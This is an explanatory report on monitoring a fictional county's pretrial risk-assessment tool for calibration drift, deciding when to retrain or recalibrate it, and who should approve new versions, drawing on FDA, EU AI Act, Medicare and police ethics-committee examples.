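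The statistical software company JMP gives average waiting times for a chart with these settings. False alarms come once every 465 samples, or about every 39 years with monthly data. The chart catches a shift of one standard deviation (here, from 20% to 22.5%) after about 10 samples, whereas a chart that judges each sample separately takes 44. The county could lower the limit to catch changes sooner, but would get more false alarms. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, measured this trade-off in a chart of newborn babies in poor condition. For first-time mothers, raising the limit from 1 to 1.5 increased the average gap between false alarms of a rise from 1,730 births to 4,420, and the average wait to detect a real rise from 710 births to 1,300.

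A better version of the county's chart would replace the fixed 50 with the sum of the tool's predicted chances for that month's releases. If the county released more high-risk people one month, the expected number would rise, so the chart would respond only to a gap between prediction and outcome. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) proposes a CUSUM of this kind, designed to show whether a model has lost calibration and when.

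Even with the chart, the county has to wait for the follow-up period. If the rate rises in July 2024, the county would on average need about eight months of releases, then 12 months of follow-up and six of processing, so the alarm would come in about August 2026. The yearly report on 2024 would mix six months at the old rate with six at the higher one, and the first report on a full year at the higher rate would not appear until June 2027. The chart would therefore be about ten months faster, but only if the state sends arrest records every month. If the state sends them once a year, the chart could still help to date the change.

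Imperial College London has run monthly CUSUM charts of deaths in English hospitals since 2007, and it alerts both the hospital trust and the national regulator when a chart crosses its limit. The limit gives each chart a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) point out in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* that, with 135 trusts and 122 diagnoses and procedures, this still allows about 17 false alarms a year. Chance alone may have caused 19% of the alerts between 2011 and 2013. A state body that oversees many counties would have to account for the total number of charts when setting its limits.

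An alarm is also only a reason to investigate. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports that trusts found care they could improve in 69% of the cases the regulator pursued, and problems with record coding in 50%. The median time from crossing the limit to sending the letter was 15 weeks. Imperial also withheld alerts based on fewer than five expected deaths, a sensible rule that an agency could adopt for small groups.

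Any CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, but a *sequential test* can cap the chance of ever raising one. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) builds such a test as a series of bets that the model's calibration has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets make no money on average, and the chance that a starting stake of 1 ever grows to 20 is at most 5%. An agency can therefore check after every new outcome and stop when the stake reaches 20. However, the test was much slower than its best rivals at finding changes that affected only some kinds of cases. It also detects only change, so it would miss a tool that has been wrong by the same amount since its first day.

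Whichever method the county chooses, it should publish the limit before it sees the results. Otherwise, an agency that dislikes an alarm can decide afterwards that the limit was too low.

### What the county can report at once

Some useful figures need no follow-up. The county can publish them within weeks:

- **Volumes.** The number of people booked, scored and released shows whether staff are skipping assessments, as happened in California when the emergency bail rule took effect.
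- **Missing fields.** If a jail system stops sending past missed court dates, the tool may treat everyone as having none and score them too low.
- **Score distributions.** If a supplier lowers the cut-off for "high risk" on March 1, the share of people in that group will jump in the March figures.
- **Staff overrides.** More overrides may mean that judges or officers have noticed a fault. Almost none may mean that they have stopped thinking about the score.

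Control charts work for these figures too. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends charting a model's inputs because this works even when outcomes arrive late. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* applies CUSUM charts to the outputs of medical imaging software to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the software reports a finding. The charts adjust for patient characteristics such as age and sex. In the county, adjusting for charges in a similar way would help to distinguish a change in the tool from a change in the people it scores.

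Feng and colleagues also suggest tracking an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. The county could count court dates missed in the first three months, using data from the local court without waiting for the state.

### A layered schedule

These figures become available at different speeds, so the county should report them on different schedules.

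| How often | What the county reports | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Volumes, missing fields, scores, overrides | Broken data feeds, changed cut-offs, a new mix of people |
| Quarterly | Court dates missed within three months | Large changes in attendance |
| Monthly, if the state sends arrest records that often | CUSUM of 12-month outcomes against predictions | Small, lasting losses of calibration |
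| Yearly | Calibration and AUC for a full year's releases | Changes of about three points, and any loss of ranking |
| Every three years | Calibration and error rates by group, on pooled data | Gaps of about four points for a tenth of the caseload |

The yearly report should still include the figures for each group, with their confidence intervals, so that a very large gap can be seen before the pooled analysis. If the CUSUM raises an alarm, the county should tell the oversight body immediately and check the data before considering changes to the tool.

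The monthly figures can look healthy while the tool gets worse, because they may not reflect a change in how the factors relate to the outcome. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated waits of 30 to 180 days for the outcome. A combination of indicators that needed no outcome data detected every change that affected the inputs but missed the changes that didn't, as any method without outcome data must.

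*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a similar failure with a model that predicts whether people will seek mental health treatment. As the model deteriorated, tests on its three most important inputs found nothing unusual. Other input checks raised occasional alarms, but these were unrelated to the actual drift. A check on outcomes caught the decline quickly when outcomes were available immediately, but with realistic delays it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

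Monitoring software that estimates accuracy from the model's own probabilities doesn't fill this gap, because the estimate assumes that those probabilities are still right. If the county's tool gives people a 40% chance and their real rate is 20%, the software will still estimate that 40% of them will have the outcome. Solozobov notes that such estimates usually overstate a model's accuracy just when its calibration is getting worse.

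This is a good argument against treating monthly figures as evidence of accuracy, but not against publishing them, since a broken data feed can distort hundreds of scores long before any outcomes are known. However, an oversight body that receives twelve reassuring reports a year may stop asking for the yearly report, which comes later and may be less welcome. Every monthly report should therefore state the latest release date among people whose outcomes the county has checked, along with the predicted and observed rates for their cohort. In June 2026, even if the yearly report were on time, that date would be December 31, 2024.

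## When should a deployed model be retrained?

An alarm on the county's control chart shows that the tool's predictions match outcomes less closely than before, but someone still has to decide whether to retrain it. Agencies can retrain on fixed dates, such as every January, or when a measure crosses a threshold, such as when the AUC falls below 0.62. They can also retrain once the expected cost of keeping the old version exceeds the cost of replacing it.

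The cost comparison is the hardest to carry out, but it's the place to start, because a date or threshold only makes sense if it gives roughly the same answer.

### A formula for the interval

Suppose a newly trained tool causes no avoidable losses, and its monthly losses then grow by *a* dollars every month. After *t* months it is losing *at* dollars a month, and over *T* months the losses add up to *aT*²/2. If each retraining costs *K*, the average monthly cost is

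K/T + aT/2

Frequent retraining makes the first term large, and infrequent retraining makes the second term large. The total is lowest where its derivative, −K/T² + a/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2K/a)

Suppose *K* is $180,000 in the fictional county. Each wrong decision caused by an outdated score costs $5,000, including both harm to the person and public expense, and the monthly number of such decisions rises by one every two months. Then *a* is $2,500 per month per month, and *T* is √144, or 12 months. If public review quadruples *K* to $720,000, *T* doubles to 24 months.

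| Months between retrainings | Retraining, per month | Average losses, per month | Total | Total if K is $720,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $30,000 | $7,500 | $37,500 | $127,500 |
| 12 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |
| 24 | $7,500 | $30,000 | $37,500 | $60,000 |
| 36 | $5,000 | $45,000 | $50,000 | $65,000 |

Rough estimates of *K* and *a* are good enough. The county would have to misjudge one of them by a factor of four to retrain twice or half as often as it should, and even that would raise the total cost by only 25%. But an extreme schedule, such as monthly retraining, would cost about $181,000 a month, six times the minimum.

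At the best interval, the losses since the last retraining add up to *K*. A county that can't estimate *a* in advance could therefore keep a running total of estimated losses and retrain when it reaches $180,000.

Computing makes up very little of *K*. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) timed the training and recalibration of models that predict clicks on advertisements, using millions of records. Training took more than 20 minutes and recalibration one to three seconds. A county's points tool would need far less computing, so nearly all of its $180,000 would pay for staff time to match records, test the new version, hold the public review and train the people who use it.

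### Where the formula breaks down

The county's newest usable outcomes belong to people it released 18 months earlier, so a retrained model is at least 18 months out of date on its first day. The formula omits this delay. Including it makes the average monthly cost K/T + a(18 + T/2). The best interval is still 12 months, but the delay adds $45,000 a month, which is more than the $30,000 that depends on the schedule. Cutting three months from the processing time would save $7,500 a month, as much as moving from a 24-month schedule to a 12-month one. The county should probably work on getting data sooner before it focuses on retraining dates.

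After a sudden change, a model may need retraining before there is enough new data to retrain it. Suppose a new bail law takes effect three months after a retraining and immediately pushes losses to $40,000 a month. Waiting nine months for the next fixed date would cost $360,000, twice the price of retraining. But retraining at once would achieve nothing, because every recorded outcome comes from the old law. *When to Retrain after Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) explains that a model refitted too early learns noise, while refitting too late keeps the old version in use longer than necessary. The paper proposes a test that estimates how much new data is enough. On data from four fields, the test matched or beat the best fixed amount. It relies on each observation following from the one before, as readings from a machine do, so it wouldn't suit a series of unrelated defendants.

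Triggered retraining can work when conditions change suddenly, if outcomes are known quickly. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models that predicted whether hospitalized COVID-19 patients in New York City would survive 28 days. The developers checked calibration on a moving window of 2,000 patients and updated the models whenever the calibration error passed a threshold. The updated models always did better than the originals. The fictional county would need eight months to release 2,000 people and another 18 months to learn their outcomes.

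Drift can also be too slow to justify a yearly schedule. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports relatively minor drift in a US Veterans Health Administration algorithm between 2016 and 2019, before the pandemic brought a sudden change. If the county's monthly losses grew by only $100 each month, the formula would give a retraining interval of five years.

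### Tests of cost-based rules

The most thorough comparison is *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025). It scores a retraining schedule by summing the model's error rate in each period and adding a penalty, α, for every retraining. The penalty is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong. The county has 3,000 releases a year and each error costs $5,000, so getting every case wrong would cost $15,000,000 a year. One retraining costs $180,000, so α is 0.012.

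They also prove that the best schedule over *n* periods never contains more than n − √(α/L) retrainings, where *L* is the most the error rate can change when the training data is one period newer. In the county, a year of drift adds six wrong decisions to every 250, so *L* is about 0.024. Over five years, the limit is 5 − √0.5, or about 4.3, so the county should retrain at most four times. If public review quadruples the cost of retraining, the county should retrain at most three times.

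Their own method fits a small regression to the past error rates of several versions of a model and forecasts the error rates of present and future versions. It recommends retraining only if a pessimistic estimate of the total cost is lower with retraining than without. They tested it on two synthetic datasets and five real ones, which covered electricity prices, flight delays, fake restaurant reviews, video game reviews and photographs of wild animals. They compared it with three drift detectors and three versions of CARA, an earlier cost-based method, one of which picks the best fixed interval from past data. The new method had the lowest combined cost on six datasets, and CARA had a slightly lower cost on flight delays.

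The results on electricity prices show how the rules differ.

| Rule | Retrainings when expensive (α = 0.9) | Combined cost | Retrainings when cheap (α = 0.1) | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |
| Forecast of costs | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Fixed interval | 1 | 3.34 | 1 | 2.54 |
| Drift detector (ADWIN, 5% setting) | 1 | 3.27 | 1 | 2.47 |

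The detector retrained equally often in both cases because it ignores cost. A more or less sensitive setting might have done better, but as Regol and colleagues point out, nobody can know in advance which setting suits a given cost. Their method would also be hard for a county to use, because in the main tests it learned from seven earlier periods, each with its own trained model. A county could produce those models only by refitting its tool retrospectively on years of old records.

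Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, offers a simpler rule, which an agency could apply on a spreadsheet. It should retrain when

P(shift) > cost of retraining / cost of missing a real shift

If retraining costs $180,000 and missing a shift until the next decision would cost $600,000, the county should retrain once it thinks a shift is more than 30% likely. Katz suggests raising the estimated probability around known events such as policy changes, and doubling and halving each cost to see whether the decision changes. The article reports no experiment. Its best argument is that this method helps make an agency accountable, because the agency can show an auditor the evidence and costs behind its decision to retrain or not.

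Katz concedes that the rule can't settle a decision when people disagree about how to weigh the harms. With pretrial tools they certainly will disagree, for example about how many missed court dates are as bad as one needless week in jail. An official who gives wrongful detention little weight will get a low *a* and a long interval, but the rule at least requires the official to write that weight down.

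Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, used a simulation to compare retraining triggers with fixed retraining dates. The main trigger measured how far the deployed model had fallen behind a shadow copy that kept learning from new data. In all 72 scenarios with drift, its combined cost was lower than that of the best fixed schedule the simulation could find, by about a third on average. However, its cost was only about 2.5% lower than that of a well-tuned CUSUM, the kind of control chart the county already keeps, and was higher in 14 scenarios. A more elaborate version, which compared forecast losses directly with the cost of retraining, beat the CUSUM in only 6. Almost all the benefit came from retraining in response to evidence rather than on fixed dates, so a county with a decent control chart would gain little from a more complex trigger.

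In the scenarios without drift, the calendar schedule still led to about 47 retrainings in 200 periods, compared with 1.4 for the main trigger. But new outcomes arrived in every period of the simulation. An agency that waits 18 months for outcomes would respond to drift much later, and its triggers would lose some of their advantage.

Another experiment did include delayed outcomes. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, built a software agent that learns from experience when to update a model. They tested it mainly with a model that predicted which of 120,000 flights, in batches of 200, would arrive more than 15 minutes late. They compared the agent with never updating, updating every 10 batches, updating every 64 batches (about as often as the agent did), and updating when a drift measure stayed above a threshold for three batches in a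 row.

The agent updated the model after 1.6% of batches, compared with 9.9% for the 10-batch schedule and 11.5% for the threshold rule. It used 88% less computing time than the schedule and 85% less than the threshold rule. It also had the highest F1 score, which combines the share of the model's warnings that were right with the share of late flights that the model flagged. The agent scored 0.207, the schedule 0.172 and the threshold rule 0.155. Delaying the outcomes by up to 10 batches did no harm.

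This is weak evidence for the agent, because the underlying model was barely better than guessing. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.51 under all three of these policies, and guessing gives 0.5. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so labeling every flight late would have given an F1 of about 0.30, higher than the model's F1 under any of these policies.

Two side results matter more for public bodies. A threshold that Valli V and Ji had calibrated on flight data didn't work reliably on electricity data until they adjusted it. The agent also updated the model 169 times when they rewarded it for accuracy, but 8 times when they rewarded it for F1. Whoever picks the performance measure may therefore have more influence over how often a model changes than whoever picks the threshold.

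### How much accuracy does less frequent retraining lose?

In stable conditions, a model that is retrained less often loses very little accuracy. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) tested ten kinds of model on sales of more than 43,000 products, using daily data from Walmart and weekly data from online sellers. The schedules ranged from weekly retraining to none for a year. Even with no retraining, most models' forecasts got less than 5% worse, and some schedules with less retraining improved the weekly forecasts. Forecasts of the range of likely sales worsened slightly more, by up to 5% or 6%. Monthly retraining often cut computing time by 75%.

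Zanotti attributes this to stable demand in both datasets. Pretrial populations can change much faster than grocery sales, so consumer loans may be a closer comparison. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used 1.35 million loans made between 2007 and 2018 to compare four policies for updating a model that predicts default. Over nine years, the model's average AUC was 0.608 both without updates and with yearly recalibration, 0.661 with yearly retraining, and 0.641 with one retraining and two recalibrations timed by a drift trigger.

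The trigger kept about 60% of the gain with a ninth of the retraining. That probably overstates its benefit, because Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds after looking at drift over all nine years, which no agency can do in advance. The loss from never retraining is more convincing, and it is large enough to rule out leaving a model alone just because retail forecasts can stay accurate for a year without retraining.

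Medical studies tend to favor occasional updates. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes six years of monitoring a model of kidney injury after a heart procedure. The monitoring led to one retraining and two recalibrations, which gave better calibration than leaving the model alone or retraining it every year. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) cite a study of 13.1 million health visits that found no consistent advantage in rebuilding a suicide risk model every year.

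### What it costs people when the version changes

Changing a model that informs decisions about people can be unfair to some of them. If a county changes its pretrial tool on March 1, two people with identical records who are booked on February 28 and March 2 may get different scores, and a judge may release one and detain the other.

Some of that difference will be chance. Suppose the tool gives weight to a fact that applies to 30 of the 3,000 people released in a year, and six of those 30 have the outcome. The standard error of that weight is √(1/6 + 1/24), or about 0.46 on the log-odds scale, and the difference between two independent yearly refits has a standard error of about 0.65. A difference of that size would move a person's predicted chance from 20% to 32% or 12%, even if nothing in the county had changed. About one refit in three would produce a change at least that large. Fitting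 each version to several years of data would reduce these swings, but the model would then rely partly on older records.

Retail forecasts show the same instability. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) measured how much successive forecasts for the same date differed, and found that they were equally or more consistent when models were retrained less often.

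However, if a predicted risk of 40% from the old version now corresponds to an actual rate of 20%, keeping that version means treating everyone it scores consistently but wrongly. Equal treatment is a good reason to avoid refits that mostly reflect noise, but it doesn't justify keeping a tool that the county knows to be wrong.

Staff also have to relearn the tool after it is retrained. A judge who has learned from experience what "high risk" means needs to know if the label now covers different people. Rahman and Tabassum note that a shift in scores can force lenders to have risk committees and regulators reapprove their cut-offs. A court would need at least a new bench guide.

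Appeals and complaints often concern a version of the model that is no longer in use. If a county retrains every year and people can challenge a decision for three years, it has to keep as many as four versions in working order, with their weights, cut-offs and documentation, so that it can reproduce a disputed score.

Frequent changes also make the tool harder to evaluate. With one year of data, the county can reliably detect an error in a small group's rate only if the error is at least about 7.5 percentage points. If the county replaces the tool every year, no version accumulates enough outcomes to detect a smaller error. *K* should include all of these drawbacks, which would lengthen the interval considerably even if refitting cost nothing.

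### Fixed dates or triggers?

The case for fixed retraining dates is mostly political. An agency can budget for them, a supplier can write them into a contract, and a legislator can tell without any statistics whether a January deadline was met. If an official postpones the work, someone outside the agency is likely to notice. But a fixed date can force the agency to replace a sound model, with all the work and expense of a new version, for no benefit. It can also leave a bad model in place for most of a year.

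Triggers respond to what has happened, and in the simulations they led to much less unnecessary retraining. But the agency or its supplier usually chooses the measure, the threshold and the data. An agency that doesn't want to retrain could choose the AUC as its measure, which barely changed when the fictional county's predictions became twice the real rates. It could also set the threshold very low, or be slow to collect the outcomes that the trigger needs in order to fire.

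The best arrangement is probably to require the county to decide in writing, after each yearly report, whether to keep, recalibrate, retrain or withdraw the tool, and to give its reasons. An alarm from the control chart or a change in the law would bring the decision forward. The oversight body would set the measures and thresholds in advance, along with a maximum age at which the tool lapses unless the body renews it. This keeps the visible deadline without requiring a new version every year. The arrangement depends on the oversight body reading the reasons, because otherwise an agency could keep the tool every year without properly justifying it.

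### When recalibration or withdrawal is better

Recalibration is usually the right response when the tool still ranks people well but its predicted rates are inaccurate. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, advises that in this situation simple recalibration often improves calibration about as much as more complex revisions, while poor ranking may require new weights. Adjusting the intercept keeps everyone in the same order, but some people will cross a cut-off unless the county moves the cut-offs too.

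Adjusting the intercept also needs far fewer outcomes than refitting all the weights. Ma and colleagues built a score from a 2015 survey of US high school students and applied it to four later surveys. Its AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but it overestimated the average risk in three of them. With 250 new records, refitting all the weights lowered the AUC by about 0.04, and adjusting the intercept gave better results in all 50 repetitions. Adjusting the intercept still took a reasonable amount of data. It met their calibration standard in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 records, and in at least 92% with 2,000. The county would need four to eight months of releases to collect that many records.

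More flexible recalibration can make a model's performance less stable. When Rahman and Tabassum fitted a new correction curve every year, the average calibration error fell from 0.035 to 0.026, but performance varied more from year to year than it would have without recalibration. A county that recalibrates often should therefore adjust one parameter, or at most two.

Withdrawing the model is better when neither repair can work in time. After a major change in bail law, the county would need 30 months to collect and process outcomes for the first full year of releases. Until then, its tool's estimates would reflect the old law. The county could check missed court dates after three months and keep using the tool if the predictions held up. If they didn't, it should suspend the tool until it has enough data.

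A tool may also not be worth maintaining. With yearly retraining and an 18-month delay, retraining and outdated scores cost the county an average of $75,000 a month. If a perfectly current tool would improve on judges' unaided decisions by less than that, the tool is not worth keeping on any retraining schedule. Few agencies could make this comparison today, because it requires estimating how well judges would do without the score. The county should also decide beforehand what judges will use if it withdraws the tool. Otherwise, officials will be tempted to keep a bad score because they have nothing to replace it with.

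## Who must approve a retrained model before it is used?

Who must approve a retrained model depends on the field. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a range of future changes to a medical device, which the manufacturer can then make without asking again. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial change, but for most public-sector models the provider does this itself. The US Medicare agency publishes a proposed refit, takes comments and then decides. West Midlands Police, in England, takes its models to a committee that can only advise. In the US federal prison system, the Attorney General approves new versions of the risk tool.

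Whoever decides needs much the same evidence, and most of it comes from tests that a county could run on its own records.

### Testing the candidate version

Suppose the fictional county decides in July 2026 to retrain its pretrial tool. By then it knows the 12-month outcomes of everyone it released up to December 2024. It first saves a snapshot, a dated copy of the records and the code that prepares them, which nobody edits afterwards. Courts and police continually correct their records, so without a snapshot, a reviewer who repeated the analysis in October would get different figures and couldn't tell whether the model or the data had changed.

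The developers fit the candidate version to records of people released in 2022 and 2023, and the county holds back the 2024 records for the test. The developers shouldn't have access to the 2024 records, because if they can test one version after another on the same people, they will eventually find one that does well by luck. The FDA asks device manufacturers to explain how they will prevent this.

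The drawback of holding back 2024 for testing is that the candidate model is not trained on the most recent year. The county could refit it on all three years after it passes the test, but judges would then be using weights that nobody has tested. A reasonable compromise is to allow the refit only if it uses the same procedure and puts nearly everyone in the same risk group as the tested version.

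Next, both versions score the same 3,000 people from 2024. With one year of releases, chance can move the AUC by roughly 0.025 in either direction, but much of that error cancels when both versions score the same people. The county should also test a third version, the old tool with only its intercept adjusted. If that does as well as the candidate, retraining has added nothing beyond what the adjustment achieves. The pass marks have to be in writing before anyone sees the results.

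The test also covers only people judges released after seeing the old tool's scores, so it may provide little evidence about those whom the old tool rated high-risk and judges detained.

Subgroup checks are harder because subgroups are small. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 23* requires government agencies to evaluate their models for bias, including for intersecting groups, but one year of data from the county's group of 300 people would reliably reveal only errors of about 7.5 percentage points or more. A simpler check is to compare the candidate's scores with the current model's, which requires no outcome data. If the candidate raises that group's average score from 20% to 26% and leaves everyone else's unchanged, the county can see this the same day. The rise may be justified, but the developers should have to explain it.

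### Who would change risk group?

The county should then list everyone whose risk group would change. Here is an invented result for the 3,000 people released in 2024.

| Old group | New: low | New: medium | New: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,080 | 120 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Medium | 210 | 900 | 90 | 1,200 |
| High | 0 | 150 | 450 | 600 |
| Total | 1,290 | 1,170 | 540 | 3,000 |

The update moves 570 people (19%) to a different risk group, including 240 who move into or out of "high". The change looks smaller in the totals, where the high-risk group shrinks only from 600 to 540.

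The choice of version matters most for these people, so their outcomes are worth checking separately. Suppose 30 of the 90 people who move up to "high" had the outcome (33%), compared with 30 of the 150 who move down to "medium" (20%). The candidate seems to have moved the right people, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. If the two rates had been equal, the county would be relabeling 240 people for no visible benefit.

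Someone who knows the cases should also read a sample of the files. A probation officer may notice that most of the people whose scores rose share a charge that the prosecutor stopped filing last year, which no summary statistic would show. The county should make a second list for people it detained, because the retrained model will score them too.

### Parallel run, sign-off and a way back

For the next three months, the county runs both versions on everyone booked into jail, but judges see only the old scores. Three months is too short to test 12-month predictions, but it can reveal faults that don't show up in old records. For example, a field that clerks usually fill in a week after booking is complete in the snapshot but blank when the tool runs.

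An official who took no part in building the candidate model then signs it off or rejects it, and files the reasons with the test results, including any failures. The public notice should give the date of the change, the data behind the new version, its measured accuracy and the number of people who would change group. Defense lawyers need the date to tell which version scored their client.

The county should also keep the old version ready to run and decide beforehand what would make it switch back. Twelve-month outcomes arrive too late to be triggers, so the triggers have to be figures the county can see quickly, such as a share of high-risk scores well outside the range in the parallel run, or a jump in court dates missed within three months. Since the county has already judged the old version out of date, the best fallback may be the old weights with an adjusted intercept.

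### Approving a range of changes in advance

The FDA long approved only "locked" algorithms, so a manufacturer that wanted to retrain a device's model generally needed a new review. In December 2022, Congress allowed an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without another application. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and a new edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

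A plan has three parts. The first describes each intended change, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patients and the same type of scan, and how often the manufacturer expects to make it. The second sets out the method, including where the data will come from, what triggers retraining, which tests the new version must pass and how users will learn of it. The third assesses the risks of each change and of all the changes together. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, all within the device's existing intended use.

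Under the December 2024 text, manufacturers should test each new version against both the original device and the last modified one. A manufacturer that can't resolve a failed test should record the failure and not release the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Departing from an authorized plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction.

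A county's oversight body could adopt most of this approach. It might approve in advance any refit that uses the same factors and cut-offs, passes the agreed tests and moves fewer than 10% of people to another risk group. Adding a new factor, such as housing status, would need a full review. The candidate in the table would also need one, because it moves 19%.

Under a change plan, nobody outside the company checks a particular update before its release, and the FDA doesn't intend to review the adequacy of the planned changes again later. That is tolerable when the regulator can take a product off the market, but few of the bodies that oversee pretrial tools have any comparable power. Dabek and colleagues studied the years 2023 to 2025 and found that most makers of AI devices don't use change plans, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

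### A new assessment after a substantial modification

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes into use. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment even if the system stays with the same user, such as an agency updating a tool it already has.

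The European Commission's *Recital 128* counts a change as substantial if it may affect the system's compliance or if the system's purpose changes, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. For systems that keep learning after they go into use, changes to the algorithm and its performance don't count if the provider determined them in advance and covered them in the first assessment. This exemption is close to the FDA's plan but gives far less detail about what a provider has to specify.

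The Act is less clear about a tool that staff refit by hand every two years. The recital describes continued learning as automatic adaptation, which doesn't fit a manual refit. However, Article 3 defines a substantial modification as one that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, so a properly planned refit should also be exempt from a new assessment. An unplanned refit would need one if it affected compliance, for example by making the system less accurate for one group. But the provider may not know whether compliance is affected until it has done most of the testing that an assessment would involve. Even for medical devices, where regulators have more experience with software updates, Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* describes the rules for products that keep learning as unclear.

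The bigger limitation is that, for most of the public-sector uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider assesses its own system and no outside body has to approve it. An agency that built its own model would therefore approve its own retrained version. The new conformity assessment would be a weaker safeguard than its name suggests, though it would at least leave a record for a regulator to inspect.

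### Public comment on each refit

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) pays private insurers to cover people who choose a Medicare Advantage plan. It pays more for members with higher predicted costs, which a model estimates from their age, sex, diagnoses and other characteristics. Each year CMS must publish any proposed change to its payment methods and allow at least 30 days for comments. CMS calls refitting the model "recalibration", but it is retraining because the weights are re-estimated.

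In the latest cycle, for payments in 2027, CMS proposed on January 26, 2026 to replace a model fitted to 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending with one fitted to 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending. It took comments until February 25. The notice as a whole drew nearly 47,000 comments, a record, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*. On April 6, CMS announced that it would keep the old model.

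CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) reports that some commenters welcomed the newer data. Many wanted CMS to wait until 2028 or phase the model in, because a sudden change could destabilize smaller plans and raise premiums or reduce benefits. Others asked for more technical documents and at least 60 days' notice.

One objection concerned skin substitutes, which are used to treat wounds. Medicare's spending on them was unusually high in 2024, and CMS had since cut their prices by 90%. Commenters argued that fitting the model to 2024 spending would make Medicare overpay for patients with skin conditions and underpay for others. CMS tested this by refitting the proposed model with the lower prices. The weight on skin conditions was 42.9% higher than in the existing model under the original proposal, but only 9.5% higher with the lower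 prices. The refit lowered the average risk score across all Medicare Advantage members by just 0.1%, and the weights for lung and kidney disease were lower than in the existing model with either set of prices.

The commenters were therefore right about skin conditions and mostly wrong about the rest. The exchange also put a useful test on the public record, which an internal review might not have done. Public comment need not be slow, since the process took 70 days.

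But the decision is hard to defend on accuracy grounds. CMS wrote that a model predicts costs less accurately as it ages, and that the longer an update is delayed, the more disruptive it will be. CMS still kept the old model, because its phase-in had only finished in 2026 and insurers needed time to adjust to it. Payments in 2027 will therefore depend on spending patterns from eight years earlier. CMS considers the old model accurate enough because its predictions are within 10% of actual costs for the groups CMS checks.

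Much of the opposition was probably about money. According to CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), the refit and a routine yearly adjustment would together have cut payments by 3.32%, while the adjustment alone cuts them by 1.12%. The difference is roughly $11 billion. In the same announcement, CMS did refit its model for drug coverage to 2023 and 2024 data, partly because the drug benefit had changed and insurers needed accurate figures for their bids.

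The model that adjusts payments between insurers under the Affordable Care Act also goes through public comment each year. Regulators normally average its weights over several years of data, which limits the effect of a single unusual year, such as 2024.

A county that copied this process for a pretrial logistic regression model would probably get few comments from people awaiting trial, who, unlike Medicare insurers, usually can't pay actuaries to examine every weight. The county would need to pay someone to review the model for them, perhaps an expert working for the public defender.

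### An advisory committee with published minutes

West Midlands Police and the elected Police and Crime Commissioner who oversees it set up a data ethics committee whose members come from universities, industry, charities and policing. *Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)*, an evaluation that drew on 26 interviews, reports that since 2019 the committee has met at least quarterly and published its papers and minutes. The committee considers projects at every stage, from first ideas to finished tools, but can't block any of them.

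The committee has repeatedly discussed one model, which supports "integrated offender management", in which police and other services work with people who have offended to keep them from reoffending. West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee 03042019 MINUTES* (2019) record that police staff explained the model at the committee's first formal meeting, in April 2019. West Midlands PCC's *20190724 EC Minutes* (2019) record that they returned that July with a progress report.

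More than three years later, in November 2022, the committee reviewed results from a beta version. West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 09.11.22* (2023) record a concern that using data on suspects "fundamentally changed the nature of 'offender' management". A suspect may never have committed an offense, and no accuracy test would have revealed this problem. The minutes also record praise for how the force was evaluating the model.

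The committee can insist on very little, as its dealings with another project show. In early 2020, members questioned a model for identifying victims of modern slavery, partly because victims might face immigration enforcement. The project team replied that this was a theoretical possibility and no reason to give up a tool that could find victims (West Midlands PCC, *26032020 EC Responses and Advice*, 2020). The team also saw no reason to get legal advice from outside the police. The modern slavery work was later used in South Yorkshire and the West Midlands, until funding for the wider program ended in September 2022. Staff then deleted the data and kept the code.

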